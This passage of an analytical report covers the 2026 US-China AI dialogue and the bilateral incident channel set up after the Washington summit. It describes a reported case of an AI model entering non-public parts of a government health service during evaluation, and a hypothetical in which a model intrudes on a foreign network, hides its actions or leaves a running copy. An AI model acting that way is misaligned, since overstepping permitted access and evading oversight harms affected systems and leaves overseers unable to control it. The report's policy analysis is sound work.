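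The United States changed channels too, from its National Security Council and State Department to its Treasury and trade representative, so the change does not prove that Beijing wanted to bargain. Both governments were in a hurry before a summit, and the channel between Bessent and He Lifeng was the one that worked. The two men already met regularly, had their presidents' trust, and had kept talking through several disputes over tariffs.

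The arrangement has drawbacks for safety. Neither Bessent nor He is an expert on frontier models, and each has other things to ask for. If the trade truce lapses in January, the officials responsible for the AI dialogue will also be arguing about tariffs.

### The Washington summit and its two accounts

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, and both governments announced the dialogue and the channel on the 26th. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough in the summit as a whole, although analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

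The Chinese version comes from Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and later official statements. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech on 10 November in which Bessent gave more detail.

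| Subject | China's account | The American account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | AI dialogue | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | In November | By November |
| Incident channel | For "AI-related incidents" | For SI incidents; direct alerts about serious ones |
| Detailed agenda | None given | Testing models before release; keeping human judgement in command |
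| Global rules | The UN should be the main channel | Dialogue must not drift towards "global governance" |

The two accounts agree on the main facts, which is helpful after the confusion over what Xi and Trump said about military AI in Shenzhen. They differ mostly in what the American side added. Beijing has neither contradicted nor adopted Bessent's agenda.

The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence", instead of "artificial intelligence". Chinese officials have not adopted the term in their own statements. In Xinhua's Korean-language account of the Shenzhen meeting in November, Trump speaks of cooperation on "super intelligence" and Xi speaks of AI. The wording could matter if a Chinese or American official argued that an accident with an ordinary chatbot or drone fell outside a channel for superintelligence.

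The disagreement about global rules is more serious. Kratsios wrote after the summit that the United States rejected any attempt to build "a globalist scheme of control" over AI. Two days after the announcement, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether talks with Washington would be enough to govern AI worldwide. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that China wanted the UN to remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). His answer met Cai's third condition and reassured the countries that had joined WAICO two months earlier.

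Guo also described the AI dialogue as integral to a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Foreign Minister Wang Yi had just explained what Beijing means by these terms in Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). He said that fairness includes not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage", and that reciprocity means giving each country's concerns equal attention. Washington openly uses chip controls to preserve an American advantage, so Beijing could cite these principles to bring chips into the AI dialogue. By early December it had not publicly done so, even after the new American rule of November.

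China's most likely reasons for its decisions in September seem to be steadier relations and a share in managing AI risk. The channel lets Beijing find out quickly about American accidents. It also presents China as Washington's equal in the most important technology of the day, while Beijing gives up almost nothing. Relief from chip controls does not explain this round well, because Beijing agreed without getting any. Military stability may have played a part, since the governments promised on the same day to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces.

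### An incident alert, from detection to reply

The channel might have to handle accidents like one at OpenAI in June 2026. EconoTimes reports that during internal training and evaluation, a model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients.

Suppose a model at an American laboratory did the same to a provincial health insurance system in China. The times below are guesses, and the sequence assumes everyone acts fairly quickly.

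| Time | What should happen | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The laboratory's monitors notice strange traffic; engineers stop the model and trace the traffic to China | The model has hidden what it did, or left a copy running elsewhere |
| 3 hours | The company informs the US government | It is unsure whether it has to, and its lawyers advise waiting |
| 8 hours | Officials judge the incident serious and send an alert | They decide that it is a minor breach, because no patient records were taken |
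| 9 hours | A duty officer in Beijing passes the alert to cyber specialists | The alert sits overnight with a trade official |
| 12 hours | The specialists find the intrusion and close the gap | They found it earlier and have already blamed American spies |
| 24 hours | Beijing replies with its findings and asks whether the model is fully contained | It stays silent, so as not to reveal what its defenders can see |

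The process is most likely to fail at the eight-hour decision. Stan notes that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident, and the phrase "serious enough to count as a national security event" leaves each government to judge for itself. American officials would be judging an embarrassing accident at an American company and would have a strong incentive to find it minor. If they said nothing and Chinese specialists found the intrusion a week later, Beijing would reasonably ask what else Washington had not disclosed.

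An agreed threshold could make the decision depend less on judgement. The governments might promise, for example, to report any AI system that entered a computer network in the other country without its operator's instructions. They would also need a deadline for acknowledging an alert, such as two hours, and an understanding that an alert is not an admission of guilt. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries still lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common idea of how to respond, and that without them one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

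Thresholds would not solve the problem of trust, because both countries also hack each other on purpose. American and Chinese intelligence agencies would never report their own operations through the channel. If an alert said that an American model had entered a Chinese network by accident, officials in Beijing would have to consider whether this was a cover story for espionage. The Americans could support their account with logs of the model's actions. But Chinese engineers might also learn from detailed logs how the model got in, which the US government would want to keep secret.

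Honest alerts about frontier models would probably go mostly from Washington to Beijing for now, because American developers are ahead. China would learn about dangers several months before its own models might pose them, and it would rarely have to report anything comparable. This makes the channel equally attractive to a government that is worried about AI and to one that only wants to know what American laboratories are doing. The first serious alert from Beijing about a Chinese model would be much better evidence of motive than the agreement to set up the channel.

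Sheehan, who supports talks on AI, had "very low expectations" before the May summit that the two governments would call each other when something went wrong. He would focus instead on technical meetings about how to test models for dangerous abilities. He thinks Chinese laboratories test for such risks far less thoroughly than American ones, partly because complying with content rules takes up so much of their attention. The United States would gain if they improved. Knowing how to test for an ability can help a developer build it, but Sheehan believes the two countries could exchange fairly general information without much danger.

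Kyle Chan of Brookings also suggests starting with small technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could slow even those. McGuire, who doubts that Beijing will bargain in good faith, would expect even less. Chinese support for the talks comes with suspicion of American intentions. Cai wanted incident reporting and crisis communication, but also saw that Washington could easily use "AI security" to justify new restrictions. Two months after the two sides agreed on the channel, Washington's new chip rule gave Chinese sceptics a good example.

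### Did the November round take place?

It is unclear whether the two governments held the round they had planned for November. On 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that each side had presented its views in conversations "at a technical level" but that there was nothing to announce, and he called the matter "a work in progress", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). Bessent said the same day that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. A week later, the day before leaders gathered there, the governments still had not announced a date for a separate AI round.

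Public accounts of the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November do not establish whether the promised round of the dialogue took place. China's published account, from Xinhua, mentions neither a round nor the incident channel. Bessent's televised remarks about the trip, as AsiaOne reported them, concerned human involvement in military decisions. The governments may count the technical conversations or the summit itself as the promised exchange, and the American phrase "by November" would allow for talks held earlier in the autumn. Officials may also have met quietly, or the round may have been delayed. No list of participants or agreed result had become public by early December.

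The trade talks were easier to follow. According to Ng, China's commerce ministry said that the new Board of Trade, which is meant to negotiate tariff cuts, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and that a working group on agriculture would meet soon. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told her that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips. He thought an early agreement on farm trade could build some trust for the harder subjects.

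In the published account of the Shenzhen talks, Xi's call for human control of AI is a single sentence, after trade, drugs, illegal migration and online fraud. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump used the wider APEC meeting there to oppose global rules that might hold AI back. Xi could therefore appear more responsible than Trump without offering anything new. The two sides did agree to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", which suggests that Beijing still sees AI talks partly as it did in 2024, as one of several supports for the relationship.

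After the trip, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks. He insisted that competition would not affect the agreement on military decisions. But by 28 November neither government had explained how that agreement would work in practice, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

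Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their simplest useful announcement there would be which office in each capital will answer the incident channel and what that office has to report.
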